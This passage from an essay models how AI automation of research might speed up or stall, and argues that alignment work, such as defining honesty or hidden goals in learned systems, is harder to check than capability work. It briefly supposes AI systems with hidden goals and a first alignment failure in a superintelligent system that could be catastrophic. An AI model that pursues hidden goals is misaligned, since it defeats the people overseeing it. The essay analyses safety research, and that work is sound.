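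The account of "growth spurts" is close to the bottleneck model. Suppose that running an AI system involves two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one. Making that process a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost to 50.5% of the original, so efficiency almost doubles. Progress looks fast at first, then stalls because AI can't improve the other process.

Jaffe and Sherburn added better research taste to this calculation. They found that the feedback loop would sustain itself under most of the assumptions Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible if AI directed everything in the laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself under only about half of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. A modest continuing need for people could therefore determine whether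 AI progress becomes self-sustaining.

### Uneven automation of capability and alignment research

The share of work that needs conceptual leaps may differ between *capabilities* research, which makes AI systems more able, and *alignment* research, which tries to make them do what people intend. Researchers can measure whether a new training method is faster. But conceptual alignment work includes deciding what should count as honesty or a hidden goal in a learned system, and nobody can score that until someone has found the right concept.

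If $f$ were 0.1 for capabilities and 0.5 for alignment, with $s = 20$ in both, one calendar year would bring 6.9 years of progress in capabilities and 1.9 in alignment. These numbers are invented, but several researchers give reasons to expect such a difference. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster. Baig, Joren and Benton write in *TASTE* that automating safety research will require skill at tasks that are hard to verify, such as proposing and judging research ideas. Their benchmark, which is separate from TasteVal, tests whether models can identify which of two safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic explains on its Alignment Science blog that people often disagree about such proposals, so the benchmark uses only cases where they agree. This makes scoring possible, but it may exclude the unfamiliar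 ideas that divide experts.

Demski's remark about trying again also points to a difference between capability and alignment research. Researchers lose time and money when a capability experiment fails, but the first serious alignment failure in a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to run another experiment. Alignment researchers would then need the right concepts before the decisive test, as Lobachevsky needed confidence in his geometry before anyone had a model of it.

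Some alignment work, however, can already be scored. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment in which AI agents improved methods for training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The agents did better than humans, though the human comparison was limited. TasteVal's tasks also include making models resist hostile prompts. Some capability research is hard to check too, since Cunningham and colleagues count designing new architectures among the work that takes a lot of resources to verify. Both fields therefore include a mix of checkable and uncheckable work, though a good score on a stand-in problem may not carry over to the real one.

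The stall argument also applies to capability research. If stronger AI needs conceptual leaps that machines can't make, that research will slow down and people will have more time for alignment. The dangerous case is that existing concepts are enough to build much stronger AI but not enough to make it safe. AI's history of small steps and how far old ideas went in the 2026 proofs make the first of these conditions more plausible than it seemed a year ago.
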